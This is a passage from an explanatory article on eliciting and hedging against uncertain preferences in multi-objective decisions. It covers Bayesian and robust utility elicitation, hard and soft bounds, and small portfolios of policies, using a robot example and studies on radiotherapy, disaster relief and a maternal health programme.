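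If the three values of p start out equally likely, the mistaken answer lowers the probability that p is 0.5 from a third to 17%. The robot then spends 49% of the hour on speed instead of 36%, and the owner loses 0.61 instead of 0.94.

Bourdache and colleagues compared the two approaches on a problem of choosing from 100 items under a budget, with five objectives. About 24% of the simulated answers were wrong. The method that discards parameters never got more than 94% of the best attainable utility, and in three quarters of the trials it got 90% or less. The Bayesian method required more questions, but from the sixth question onwards it got at least 95% in three quarters of the trials.

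The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated users made exactly the kind of errors it assumes. Each user also cared about only one of the five objectives, so the test involved no real trade-offs. The utility function was a weighted sum, and Bourdache and colleagues leave handling nonlinear functions efficiently to later work.

A system can set an error budget instead of using probabilities. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) keeps every utility function that fits the answers to within a fixed total error. A larger budget leaves more functions possible and lowers the utility the method can guarantee.

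### Every function of the right shape

An owner's preferences may not fit any power mean, so preference-robust optimisation assumes only the general shape of the utility function. Armbruster and Delage's version considers every concave utility function that is consistent with the owner's answers. Haskell and colleagues extend the idea to several objectives and to a larger class, the increasing quasi-concave functions, which rate a blend of two outcomes at least as highly as the worse of the two.

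This assumption is weak, but it still lets a system infer preferences it hasn't asked about. For example, an owner who prefers (9, 1) to (3, 3) must like the midpoint of the two, (6, 2), at least as much as (3, 3). The class excludes owners who prefer either extreme to a compromise, such as someone who would accept a very fast robot or a very careful one but not one that is moderately fast and moderately careful.

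The usual rule, choosing the option with the highest worst-case utility, can be far more cautious than minimax regret. The power mean of any outcome rises with p, so the worst case is the lowest p still possible. In the example, the robot would act as if p were −1, and an owner whose p is 0.5 would get 53% of the best attainable utility. If no answer had ruled out very low exponents, the robot would maximise the lowest objective value, and the same owner would get only 33%. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) names excessive caution as a primary concern with worst-case methods when many utility functions remain possible.

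Haskell and colleagues let the analyst choose a benchmark and maximise the smallest improvement over it. This is only a partial solution, because the result depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark has the robot spend 91% of the hour on speed, any change would hurt an owner with p = 0.5. The robot therefore keeps that split, even though an owner with p = −1 would gain a great deal from a change.

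Assuming the wrong class can also make additional answers harmful. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) simulated a person who distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes, questioned by a system that assumed no distortion. After about 40 questions, the system had ruled out the person's true value function. It then overestimated how much capital the person would need to hold against a risky investment. Some utility functions still fitted every answer, so no contradiction revealed the mistake.

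The same could happen with power means. If no single p captures how an owner's preferences curve, further answers may narrow the range of p to a value that is wrong for the robot's choice. One precaution is to hold out a few answers and check whether the functions that fit the others predict them, especially for outcomes like those the robot will choose between.

### Hard floors and soft preferences

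Some owners need a minimum score on one objective, however well the robot does on the others. If a robot with a care score below 0.6 is useless to its owner, then the equal split, which scores 0.5 on care, is useless too, and so is the 79% guarantee.

In *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) represent such limits with soft-hard functions, which give each objective a strict limit (the hard bound) and a target (the soft bound), as in the radiotherapy planning system. Below the hard bound, utility is minus infinity. Above the soft bound, further gains add less and less utility, and beyond a saturation point they add none.

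Requiring a minimum score on an objective also reduces the damage from a wrong curvature. If the owner requires a care score of at least 0.3, a robot that maximises a weighted sum ends up at (7, 0.3), the same point it reached under the speed cap of 7. Even an owner with p = −1 then gets about 50% of the best attainable utility instead of nothing.

But the floor creates an extreme trade-off of the opposite kind, since the robot must give up any amount of speed to raise care from 0.29 to 0.30. That is right if the owner would refuse 0.29, but it wastes speed if 0.3 was a rough guess. Thresholded lexicographic ordering carries the same risk.

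Chen and colleagues assume the person can state the bounds in advance but not the weights. Their method finds many good options within the bounds, then selects a few so that, whatever the weights, the best of the few comes as close as possible to the best of the full set. In tests that included radiotherapy plans, engineering designs and language models that had to be both concise and informative, five options kept more than 99% of the utility of the full set.

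For a real patient with cervical cancer, the selection included a plan that beat the patient's actual plan on the measured objectives. But the 99% comes from assumed utility functions with simulated weights, so it doesn't show that a doctor would be satisfied with the five options. If a hard bound is too strict, the doctor will never see the plans it excludes. The interactive system that Chen and colleagues built on these functions partly addresses this problem with a sensitivity analysis that looks for good options the user may have overlooked.

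### A small portfolio of policies

In the robot example, a choice of three policies can suit nearly everybody, which no single policy can do. If the owner can choose among splits that spend 24%, 50% and 91% of the hour on speed, one of them gives at least 83% of the best attainable utility for every p up to 1. The equal split alone guarantees 55% over that range.

In their work on the social welfare frontier, Kim and colleagues compute such portfolios for reinforcement learning. The designer chooses a target α, say 90%, and the algorithm builds a set in which some policy reaches that share of the best attainable utility for every p from minus infinity to 1. It starts with the policy that is best for

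$$p_0 = -\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

where $N$ is the number of objectives. With two objectives and a target of 90%, this is about −6.6. The minimum and the power mean at $p_0$ are so close that the same policy also meets the target for every lower p.

The algorithm then searches for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the target, finds the best policy there, and repeats until p reaches 1. It doesn't have to check every p in between, because power means rise with p. If the policy's utility at the lower end of an interval is at least α times the best attainable utility at the upper end, the policy meets the target throughout the interval.

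Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio needs at most about

$$\frac{2 \ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

policies, where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This number doesn't grow with the number of objectives. For κ = 100 and a target of 90%, it is about 87, but no portfolio in the experiments had more than 10 policies. The table gives the share of the best attainable utility that each portfolio secured at its worst p:

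| Problem | One policy | Two policies | Three policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief, 12 groups of neighbourhoods | 71% | 90% | 94% |
| Health calls to mothers in India | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| Taxi with four routes | 66% | 61% | 97% |

The taxi results don't improve steadily, and they dip again with eight policies. Kim and colleagues attribute the later dip to randomness in training, so the guarantee depends on how well the learning algorithm performs.

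The health programme sends weekly automated voice messages, and its staff can also phone a limited number of mothers. Kim and colleagues used data on 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks and chose from 200 trained policies that favoured different groups. Three policies picked at random secured only 59% at the worst p, but the best policies for three random values of p secured 93%. Most of the benefit therefore came from varying p at all, and less came from choosing its values carefully. Careful choice mattered much more in the taxi problem, where three random values secured only 65%.

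Finding the right values of p for the health programme's seven-policy portfolio took 69 separate optimisations. A version that repeatedly adds a value of p where the portfolio seems weakest secured 99% with seven optimisations.

These guarantees assume that utility is a power mean with equal weights. An owner who cares much more about one objective, or whose preferences have another shape, may find nothing suitable in the portfolio. A wrong assumption therefore limits the options, but the owner still chooses among them by looking at what each policy achieves. The owner can also reject them all, which would not be possible if the system picked a policy without asking.

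### What remains for a person to decide

The staff of the health programme still have to decide whom to help, but they don't have to name an exponent to do so. The portfolio shows them how each policy would affect women of different ages and levels of education. Choosing among the policies is a comparison query, and as with any such query, the answer can depend on how the options are presented, so the question is worth asking again on another day.

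Somebody also has to choose the objectives, their zero points, any hard floors, how much loss is tolerable and what caution means. In the robot example, the robot spends 50% of the hour on speed if caution means protecting the owner's percentage of the best attainable utility, 59% if it means minimising regret in points, and 24% if it means maximising the worst-case utility.
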